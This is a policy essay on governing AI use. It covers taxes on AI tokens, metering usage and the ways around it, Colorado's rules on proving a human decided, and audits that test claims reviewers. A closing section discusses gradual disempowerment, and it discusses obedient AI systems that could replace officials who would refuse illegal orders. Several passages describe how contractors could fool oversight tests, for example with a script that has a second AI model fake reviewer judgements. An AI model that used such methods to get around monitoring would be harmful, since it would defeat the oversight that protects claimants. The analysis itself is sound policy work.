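Taxes have attracted much more political interest than caps, mainly as a source of revenue in case AI replaces workers. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) describes American proposals ranging from a token tax to an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. In August 2026, three Democratic members of Congress introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (Representative Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Its excise tax on tokens would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) also lists taxes on cloud computing and computer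 equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips.

Economists disagree about what governments should tax. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish between taxing what people consume and taxing what businesses use to produce it. They support a token tax on consumer chatbots, which would work like a sales tax. They would exempt sales between businesses, because the tax would otherwise build up at each stage of production and discourage companies from adopting AI. They oppose taxing compute itself, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

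Irwin and colleagues also favour taxing tokens over operations, although they concede that operations may be easier to audit. If an AI company improves its software so that a model writes the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations would fall by half while a token tax would stay the same, even though the output is worth as much as before. They propose taxing a percentage of the price, such as 10 cents on each dollar of tokens, and collecting it in the customer's country. Countries without their own AI companies would then receive some of the revenue.

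Others doubt that tokens are a good tax base. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which modelled several proposals, favours a tax on AI companies' revenue because revenue tracks the value of AI more closely than a token count does. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the debate over compute taxes relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. Irwin and his co-authors take seriously the objections that a token tax could drive AI companies abroad and that the US could retaliate, as it threatened to do over European digital services taxes. They would exempt smaller firms, start phasing the tax in only once AI profits are very large, and have groups of countries adopt it together.

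None of these taxes is meant to keep humans in charge of decisions, and the two most detailed proposals would barely affect the claims contractor. The contractor buys AI to provide a service to the insurance programme, so its tokens would be exempt as business use. Irwin and his co-authors present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the incentive to replace workers with machines, but employers who replace workers are mostly business users and so would be exempt too.

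If a government taxed business use anyway, the tax would need to be very high to affect the contractor's choice. A 10% tax would add five cents to a claim on which rubber-stamping saves $19.50. To cancel the whole saving, the government would have to charge $975 per million tokens, 39 times what the contractor pays for them.

| How the contractor decides claims | Tokens per claim | Cost per claim before the tax | Cost per claim with the tax |
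|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer works without AI | 0 | $20.00 | $20 |
| Reviewer studies the claim and gets one AI opinion | 20,000 | $20.50 | $40 |
| Reviewer studies the claim and questions the AI | 50,000 | $21.25 | $70 |
| Reviewer rubber-stamps the AI | 20,000 | $0.50 | $20 |

Even a tax this large would only make rubber-stamping as expensive as working without AI. The most careful use of AI would become by far the most expensive option, because the contractor would pay for the reviewer's time and for every question she asked.

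### What usage data show in aggregate

Usage data can be more informative about a large company or a whole industry. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use AI agents and how often the agents finish their tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile it was worth $23,000, more than double September's figure. Without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

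These figures strongly suggest that OpenAI's staff are handing over more work, but they show less clearly how much more. Spending also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. A researcher who uses $23,000 of AI a day may be running one large experiment that she designed herself, so she has not necessarily delegated ten times as many judgements as one who uses $2,400.

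The share of tasks completed without intervention is somewhat closer to a measure of delegation, because it reflects what people do as well as what the machines do. But the share is the same whether a researcher checks an agent's work carefully and finds nothing to change or never looks at it. The estimated success rate also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so an average depends heavily on which jobs people hand over.

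OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, but runtime measures activity, not who came up with the ideas. OpenAI learned more about judgement by talking to its researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

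Token counts also give extra weight to AI systems that produce a lot of text. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 63% of output tokens at organisations outside OpenAI, although only about 17% of active users there used it. A regulator who looked only at tokens might wrongly conclude that most employees had switched to agents.

Changes in hardware complicate comparisons over time. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). Each unit of compute a regulator records could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. These estimates assume the chips are fully used, so they give an upper limit on AI use and little information about what people used it for.

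### Moving work off the meter

A usage threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to avoid it. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At those rates, the contractor's $500 daily bill would fall to between about 56 cents and $56 within a year, while the AI decided as many claims as before. A rule requiring reports above $100 of daily use would no longer apply to the contractor.

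The number of tokens needed for a task changes less predictably. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens than a concise one. The token count for the same sentence also varies by language and model, so a contractor with many Spanish-speaking claimants could exceed a limit that an otherwise identical contractor met. Spending doesn't convert to a fixed number of tokens either. Epoch AI calculates that $300 a day, the reported allowance for some Apple engineers, buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the open model Kimi K2.6.

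One way for a contractor to avoid the meter is to download an open model and run it on its own computer. If one-ninth of its tokens are output, a machine running day and night would need to generate only about 26 tokens a second, which a small model on a single high-end graphics card can manage. No cloud provider would have a record of this. Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a core problem for their proposal and suggest research on registries of advanced chips and on hardware that can verify how its owner uses it. A registry of data-centre chips would help against a company with thousands of them, but the contractor's graphics card might look the same as one bought for video games.

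The contractor could also use a foreign provider. Irwin and his co-authors would tax tokens where the customer is, which would remove the advantage of moving a data centre to a low-tax country. But a government would still have to compel a provider with no local staff or assets to keep accurate logs and hand them over.

Pooled accounts hide a contractor's use even more simply. Suppose the contractor uses a claims-software company that sends the work of 200 clients to a cloud provider through one account. The provider sees 4 billion tokens a day under the software company's name and none under the contractor's. The contractor could also split its work among three accounts, each below a threshold of 10 million tokens a day. Rules on verifying customers' identities could catch the split accounts if they shared an owner, but the pooled account has an ordinary business purpose.

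### Chips designed to fit the rules

US controls on chip exports show how quickly a supplier can adapt to a technical threshold. In October 2022, the US restricted sales to China of chips that met both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which processed data just as fast but exchanged it at only 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, a similar modification of its more powerful H100.

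The A800 and H800 were both legal, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, a year after the original controls, the US removed the limit on data exchange and relied on limits on processing performance and on performance relative to a chip's size. The new rule covered both chips.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. Epoch AI explains that processing speed mostly limits how fast a model processes its input, while how fast data moves from memory mostly limits how fast it generates output. A chip that scored low on the government's measure could therefore be good at running AI models. The US began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 but said in July that it would grant them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia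 could sell the stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

An AI supplier could respond in the same way to a limit on tokens. If its customers could use no more than 10,000 tokens per claim, it could sell a product that compressed each file before the main model read it. The regulator would see token use fall by half while the AI settled as many claims as before.

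Some chips also reached China without any redesign. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled, though trade records can differ for other reasons. Regulators would have to resolve discrepancies like this before a registry of advanced chips could show who was running the chips.

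## Testing whether a human really decided

Metering shows how much work an AI system did, but not whether anyone checked it. To find that out, a regulator can make organisations prove that a human decided, as Colorado is about to do, or it can test reviewers, for example with cases whose answers it already knows.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law has no exemption for small organisations and, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, it covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules leave out. It applies when an automated output materially influences a decision. Because outsiders can rarely prove such influence, the attorney general's rules presume it in many cases. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains, from a recruiter's point of view, the version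 of the rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. The rules work in four steps.

1. The tool must count as automated decision-making technology. The statute, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.
2. If the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone, and the deployer (the organisation using the tool) reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the decision.
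3. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. It can show that she independently analysed substantial other information, and had enough time, the authority to reach her own view, and the expertise to do so.
4. If the rebuttal fails, the deployer must tell a rejected person within 30 days what role the tool played. If that person asks for a human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer.

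One of the rules' examples is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

Like the Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber, Colorado puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. An employer that doesn't want to keep those records can concede that the law applies and send the disclosures. That may be cheaper than proving independence case by case, and it would reveal some hidden delegation.

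The exclusion for summaries is a weakness, because six unfavourable sentences can settle a case without any score or recommendation.

### How the rules changed

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two alternative standards in August. Under both, the presumption applied only if the outcome was consistent with the output and either the decision-maker had seen the output or someone had used it to screen the information she received.

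Under Standard 1, an output was too minor to count only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. A deployer could not satisfy this standard by showing that other factors mattered more, but could do so by showing that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgement before the output was available, had never viewed the output, or had decided against it. Standard 2 let a deployer argue that other factors had played a significantly larger role. Its list of evidence covered authority, understanding of the subject and independent analysis of other information. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, thought deployers would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

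AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, objected that Standard 1 would count nearly every model output in a credit decision as material. It preferred Standard 2, but complained that the rebuttal factors were written as if a person made each decision, whereas high-volume lenders often rely on documented policy rules. The state chose Standard 2 for its October draft and accepted consistently applied cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal.

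Business groups still objected to the condition that the outcome match the output. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the condition confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy, since a trained reviewer will often reach the same answer as a good tool. The claims example supports the first point. An honest reviewer working independently agrees with the AI in about 92% of claims and a rubber-stamping reviewer agrees in all of them, so agreement is only weak evidence of rubber-stamping, with a likelihood ratio of 1.08. But a presumption based on weak evidence can still be useful, because it determines who must produce better evidence.

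Civil-society groups worried about the opposite error. EPIC, a privacy organisation that commented jointly with two consumer and child-advocacy groups, warned that deployers could use provisions of the draft to evade responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asked for records, made at the time of the decision, of what the human considered. Such records would be more convincing than a statement a manager writes for the attorney general months later.

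The adopted rules add two items that Standard 2 lacked in August. One is the time reasonably necessary for the review, which a deployer can't document with a job description. The other is evidence that the deployer made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output, which an employer can easily fake by staging a few such decisions.

Anyone who asks for a second review may get a more independent reviewer than the first one. The August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) barred upper management from steering this reviewer and required that she be protected from retaliation. The adopted rules let a company decline a rejected person's request in specified circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

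Colorado can't enforce any of this yet. The AI company xAI sued over the predecessor law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general can bring cases, and deployers will have 60 days to correct a violation. Nobody yet knows what evidence the state will accept as a rebuttal.

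### Evidence from outside the system

California's SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, requires employers to corroborate an automated system's output with information from outside the system. For example, if software flags a warehouse worker as too slow, her manager might ask her supervisor and learn that her scanner was broken for a week.

Corroboration can also mislead, because people who look for support usually find it. If a manager checks ten aspects of a good worker's record, and each has a 20% chance of looking bad by accident, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. He can then attach that finding to the file and dismiss her. A record of everything he checked, including what counted in her favour, would be harder to assemble selectively.

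### Recording a judgement first

Colorado's Standard 1 gave weight to a judgement recorded before the AI's answer appears. Comparing this judgement with the final decision shows how far the AI moved the reviewer. For numerical decisions, psychologists call this the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a reviewer values a loss at $1,000, sees the AI's estimate of $2,000 and settles on $1,300, she has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the estimate and 1 if she adopted it. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people estimated how much a stranger weighed from a photograph and then all received the same advice. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people.

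For yes-or-no claims, the programme can count how often the reviewer switches to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. In the claims example, the AI is right in about 63% of disagreements, so an honest reviewer should switch fairly often. But a reviewer who switches every time also abandons her answer in the cases where she was right.

Having people record an answer before they see the AI's also changes how they decide. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure made them more independent but not necessarily more accurate. They did not take longer to do the task.

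The easiest way to cheat on this test is to get an answer from another AI first. A reviewer can photograph the file and ask a chatbot on her phone, or the contractor can have a second model fill in the "first judgement" box. A lazier reviewer can enter "approve" on every claim and then adopt whatever the official system recommends. This would show in her record, because she would never keep her own answer when the AI disagreed.

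### Time spent on the file

Review time measures whether someone had the opportunity to decide. It is more useful for detecting very short reviews, like those behind Cigna's PxDx denials, than for confirming that long reviews were real.

American laboratories have worked under a related rule for decades. Federal regulations allow a cytotechnologist, who screens cervical smears for signs of cancer, to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and require that a full load take at least eight hours. A full load done in eight hours averages just under five minutes per slide. Congress called for limits in 1988, after newspapers exposed laboratories that paid screeners by the slide. The limit applies to a screener's total across all laboratories, so taking a second job doesn't raise it.

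A daily cap on approvals is simpler to check than the time spent on each file, and an employer gains less by hurrying people who have already reached it. But the cap doesn't stop a contractor from hiring 32 licence holders who each approve their daily quota in a quarter of an hour.

People readily fake activity when an employer measures it. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after investigating allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Inspectors could make faking harder by checking whether review times vary with file length. A real reviewer spends longer on a 90-page file than on a two-page one, while a simple script holds both open for about the same time. A better script would adjust the time to the number of pages, so this check would probably not work for long.

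A forced delay can still help someone who was going to look at the case anyway. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested, with 199 participants, three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that employers who adopted those designs would face complaints.

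### Disagreement and planted errors

An inspector can also count how often reviewers overrule the AI. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

That figure has several possible explanations. The software might have been right almost every time, or the staff might not have been checking. Staff might also have noticed errors but kept quiet because a change meant extra work or trouble with a manager. The rate of disagreement falls both when the AI improves and when the human stops paying attention, so a regulator can't tell from the rate alone which has happened.

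A minimum override rate would be easy to meet and could hurt claimants. Suppose the programme required reviewers to overrule the AI on 5% of claims, and the contractor chose 50 of its 1,000 daily claims at random and reversed the AI's answer. Since the AI is right 97% of the time, this would correct one or two errors and create about 48 new ones. Total errors would rise from 30 a day to about 77, well above the 50 that human reviewers make without the AI. A shrewder contractor would make harmless changes just to meet the rate, such as reducing a $400 payment to $398.

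Planted errors can show whether a reviewer rarely overrules the AI because it is usually right or because the reviewer isn't checking. The programme adds some claims with deliberately wrong AI recommendations and counts how many of these errors the reviewer catches. The right answers are known in advance, so the AI's ordinary accuracy doesn't affect the result. The table assumes that an attentive reviewer catches 80% of errors and never overrules a correct recommendation.

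| Situation | Overrides per 1,000 ordinary claims | Planted errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 3% of claims, attentive reviewer | 24 | 16 |
| AI wrong in 0.3% of claims, attentive reviewer | 2 or 3 | 16 |
| Either AI, absent reviewer | 0 | 0 |

Five planted errors may be enough to identify a reviewer who isn't checking the work. If an attentive reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

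Real reviewers are less reliable than that, especially when errors are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An attentive reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier were right in only about 20% of cases when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although they were looking at the images. A reviewer with that record would have a one-in-three chance of missing all five planted errors. Failing the test shows that she isn't exercising real authority, but it can't show whether she never opened the files or deferred to the AI after reading them.

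Airports already use this method. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. Undercover tests can be more demanding. ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

A software fault accidentally created something similar in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by giving some families incorrect risk scores. Hotline staff there use the scores to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had planned the errors, so the staff could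 not have been performing for a test.

Planted errors are easier to spot than genuine ones. Invented claimants may have unusually tidy records, and reviewers may warn each other about them. A contractor could run each file through a second AI and send its reviewers only the claims on which the two systems disagree. This would catch many planted errors and might improve accuracy, but a human would still decide very few claims. The programme also has to withdraw each planted refusal before it reaches a real person.

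### Deciding a sample again without AI

Regulators can also have licensed reviewers decide a random sample of claims without access to any AI output, then compare how often the reviewers agree with the AI on these blind claims and on their ordinary ones. If they agree with it on 92% of blind claims and 99.9% of ordinary ones, seeing the AI's answer accounts for the difference of about eight percentage points.

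Such a gap shows that the AI influenced reviewers, but not necessarily that they failed to think. A careful reviewer might often change her mind because the AI pointed to a document she had overlooked. It is more suspicious if reviewers switch to the AI's answer in nearly all disagreements, even where the AI was wrong. To find the cases where it was wrong, somebody has to establish the right answer, perhaps by having a panel examine every claim on which the blind reviewer and the AI differed.

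Laboratories that screen cervical smears have a similar safeguard. A second qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that a screener called negative, including some chosen at random, before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory can then correct any mistakes this finds before they reach patients, whereas an audit months later would find them after the results had gone out.

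Blind cases also show whether people can still do the work unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

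Reviewers who know that a claim belongs to the blind sample may take more care over it, which would hide a loss of attention in their ordinary work. They can also consult a chatbot on their phones. A contractor could assign the blind sample to its two best reviewers and leave the other 980 claims to the reviewers who work fastest. The programme can prevent this last problem by choosing the reviewers as well as the claims.

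### How large the penalty must be

Tests change a contractor's behaviour only if failing them costs more than rubber-stamping saves. Suppose an inspector audits a share *a* of finished claims, using the logs, the file and an interview with the reviewer, and recognises a share *d* of the rubber stamps she examines. If rubber-stamping saves *s* per claim, the penalty *P* for each one she catches must satisfy

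P > s / (a × d).

In the claims example, rubber-stamping saves about $20 per claim. If audits cover 1% of claims and catch half of the rubber stamps they examine, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $20 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $4,000. If the contractor rubber-stamped all 250,000 claims in a year, the inspector would audit 2,500 and catch 1,250. Penalties of $4,000 each would total $5 million, the same amount the contractor had saved.

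| Share of claims audited | Share of examined rubber stamps caught | Penalty per caught claim must exceed | Cost of audits per claim decided, at $40 an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $4,000 | $0.40 |
| 1% | 90% | $2,222 | $0.40 |
| 10% | 50% | $400 | $4.00 |
| 10% | 90% | $222 | $4.00 |

Mistaken accusations raise the required penalty. If the inspector also wrongly condemns 2% of the honest reviews she examines, a $4,000 penalty means an honest contractor expects to pay 80 cents per claim, or $200,000 a year. This reduces the contractor's reward for honesty, so the penalty must rise to about $4,167.

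A poor contractor can't pay such sums. One with $300,000 would run out of money after 75 penalties, which would take 15 working days at five a day. By then it would have saved $300,000. The programme could address this by holding back part of each payment until the audits are finished.

Field experiments suggest that audits reduce corruption but don't eliminate it. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that went missing from roughly 28% to 19%. Some officials evidently found ways around the audits or did not expect serious consequences.

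The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system in which auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. A claims programme that let the contractor hire its own auditor would probably have the same problem as Gujarat's old system.

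### Combining signals

Several weak tests can together make a strong one. An inspector who checks each reviewer over, say, a month can multiply the signals' likelihood ratios if the signals are independent of one another, both among real reviewers and among those who rubber-stamp.

| Signal | Share of real reviewers who pass | Share of rubber-stamping reviewers who pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
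| Plausible review times | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Plausible first judgements | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Most planted errors caught | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| All three | 64.8% | 1.35% | 48 |

If she began by thinking a reviewer was as likely to be real as not, three passes would raise that probability to 98%.

A contractor could defeat all three tests at once with a script that sends each file to a second AI model, enters the model's answer as the reviewer's first judgement, waits a plausible length of time and flags any claim on which the two AI systems disagree. If half of rubber-stamping reviewers have the script and it always works, about 51% of rubber-stamping reviewers pass all three tests. The combined ratio then falls from 48 to about 1.3, and the probability that a reviewer who passes all three is not rubber-stamping falls to 56%. Even if only one in ten has the script, the ratio is less than 6.

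A fourth signal from the same computer would not help much, because the script could fake that too. The inspector needs evidence that would have to be faked in a different way. The payroll shows whether the contractor paid for enough hours. In an unannounced interview, a reviewer has to explain a claim she decided the day before, with no screen in front of her. A contractor can prepare for either check, but software that watches open files won't help.

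Failed tests also need careful interpretation, because several failures can share a cause. A reviewer who really makes the decisions, but has a sick child and a heavy caseload, may rush, write careless first judgements and miss planted errors in the same week. An inspector who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would be far too sure that the reviewer was rubber-stamping.

### Costs and surveillance

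For the claims programme, testing would be fairly cheap compared with the reviews themselves. Auditing 1% of claims at $40 each costs $400 a day, and having reviewers decide another 2% blind costs $400 more. Giving each of 32 reviewers five planted claims a month adds about $150 in total reviewer time per working day. Together these tests cost roughly 95 cents per claim, or about 5% of the cost of proper review, not counting the work of designing convincing planted claims. A small employer that makes a dozen decisions a year would pay much more per decision and would have too few cases for most of these tests to be informative.

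Continuous monitoring of the reviewer's screen, keystrokes or eyes would produce more data, but it would also record medical files and private messages. It may not improve her work either. In a meta-analysis of 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers, Ravid and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and it slightly increased stress. Planted errors and blind samples are less intrusive because they test only a limited number of decisions.

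The test can also lead to the wrong person being punished. If a contractor gives one reviewer 1,000 claims a day and she misses every planted error, the test has mainly measured her workload. Fining her or taking her licence would leave the contractor free to hire someone else on the same terms. The programme should generally penalise whoever set the caseload, and hold a reviewer responsible only if she had enough time to do the work.

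### Reports from insiders

Reviewers and their colleagues know things that no test can reliably detect, such as whether a manager told them to leave files open, who wrote the script, and what happened to the last person who overruled the AI too often. They will rarely come forward if they expect to lose their jobs.

American law rewards some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a private person who sues over fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. An employee who suffers retaliation can get her job back with double the lost pay. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards are often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills,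 which may explain part of the gap, though healthcare differs in other ways too.

The False Claims Act could cover a contractor that bills a federally funded programme for decisions that required a licensed professional but that no person made. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the parents of a teenager who had died after treatment at a mental health clinic alleged that the clinic had billed Medicaid for care by unlicensed and unsupervised staff. The Supreme Court held that a provider can commit fraud by requesting payment for services while concealing that it broke a requirement, provided the requirement was material to the government's decision to pay. If officials keep paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that it was not material. An insurance programme that tolerates rubber-stamping for years may therefore be unable to punish the practice as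 fraud.

The reward is also small when the defendant has little money. If a contractor has only $300,000 left, a 15% to 30% share would be $45,000 to $90,000, which might not compensate a reviewer who never finds similar work again. In such a case, protection against retaliation and a confidential way to report to the programme or the licensing board matter more.

Delegation to AI reduces the number of potential witnesses. If each of 32 reviewers had an independent 3% chance of reporting the contractor in a given year, there would be a 62% chance that at least one did. If the contractor kept a single reviewer to approve everything, the chance would fall to 3%, and she would have to report approvals she had signed herself.

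## Whether these rules protect human authority

Even if the insurance programme could detect all rubber-stamping, it would still have to decide whether stopping it was worthwhile. In the claims example, having a reviewer decide every claim produces 5,000 more wrong decisions a year than letting the AI decide, and costs nearly $4.9 million more. People who accept these figures can still disagree about the rule because they disagree about its purpose.

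### If the AI decides better

One view is that rules should protect people from bad decisions, and that who makes them matters only if it affects the result. A claimant who is wrongly refused loses as much whether the decision came from a conscientious human or a machine. On this view, requiring human decisions means that 5,000 more claimants a year are wrongly refused for the sake of a principle they may not share.

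Medical trials give this view some support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists still took part, so the trial is better evidence for giving them AI than for removing them. In another trial, with 900 diabetic patients, a system that screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its results detected 87% of cases.

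A trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases supports the outcomes view more directly. Doctors scored 74% on their own and 76% with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had the final say and gained little from GPT-4's stronger performance. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger.

The best reply is that someone has to be able to tell when the AI no longer makes better decisions. Sánchez also describes a system that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside test at the time found that it performed poorly, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A programme that trusts an AI for its accuracy therefore still needs people who can judge cases independently. They don't have to decide every case, and a blind sample like the one described earlier might be enough.

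### Decisions without an answer key

The outcomes view also assumes that decisions have right answers. A benefits officer might have to decide whether to accept an application from a man who missed the deadline while caring for his dying mother. No later event will show whether she was right. But she can consider a reason that nobody wrote into the rules, and he can ask her to explain her decision.

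*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanizing. It also cites the argument that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement wherever a decision depends on ethics and context. On this view, letting an AI make such a decision about a claim denies the claimant just treatment as an individual, even if the decision is correct.

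But human discretion also allows prejudice to affect decisions. According to Green, American judges who use software to assess defendants often override its recommendations to release people before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Defendants in these courts may therefore be worse off because a human makes the decision.

### Officials who can refuse

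Human authority may also protect people who never deal with the official concerned. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Voters and consumers influence institutions deliberately, but governments also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so even an autocrat has to keep much of the population cooperative. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, elections might continue while governments lost an important reason to care how ordinary people were doing.

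People can lose authority to AI even if no AI system seeks power. Companies and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or because their rivals have it, and those that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can make up for the failure of another. For example, if the state supported everyone whose job AI had taken, citizens would depend on it for their income when it no longer depended on their taxes.

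*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary (O'Keefe 2026, section "Scalable Subordinates"), applies similar reasoning to officials. Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own values, must obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system built for obedience would not fear prosecution or disgrace. A single corrupt official can do only limited damage, but one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

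Suppose a politician wants the claims contractor to refuse claims from a town that voted against him. He has to persuade or deceive 32 licensed reviewers if they decide the claims, but if an AI decides them and one person signs without reading, somebody only has to change the AI's instructions.

One answer is to build AI systems that refuse too. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI*, describe systems designed to reject illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened employee. But O'Keefe concedes that the law will always have gaps and that clever systems will be good at finding them. Enforcement is also a problem because, according to Lawfare, nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent that breaks the law.

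Others may doubt that institutions depend on people's usefulness as much as Kulveit and colleagues think. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a government's growing financial independence from its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Human subordinates also often obey when they shouldn't, as the robo-signers did.

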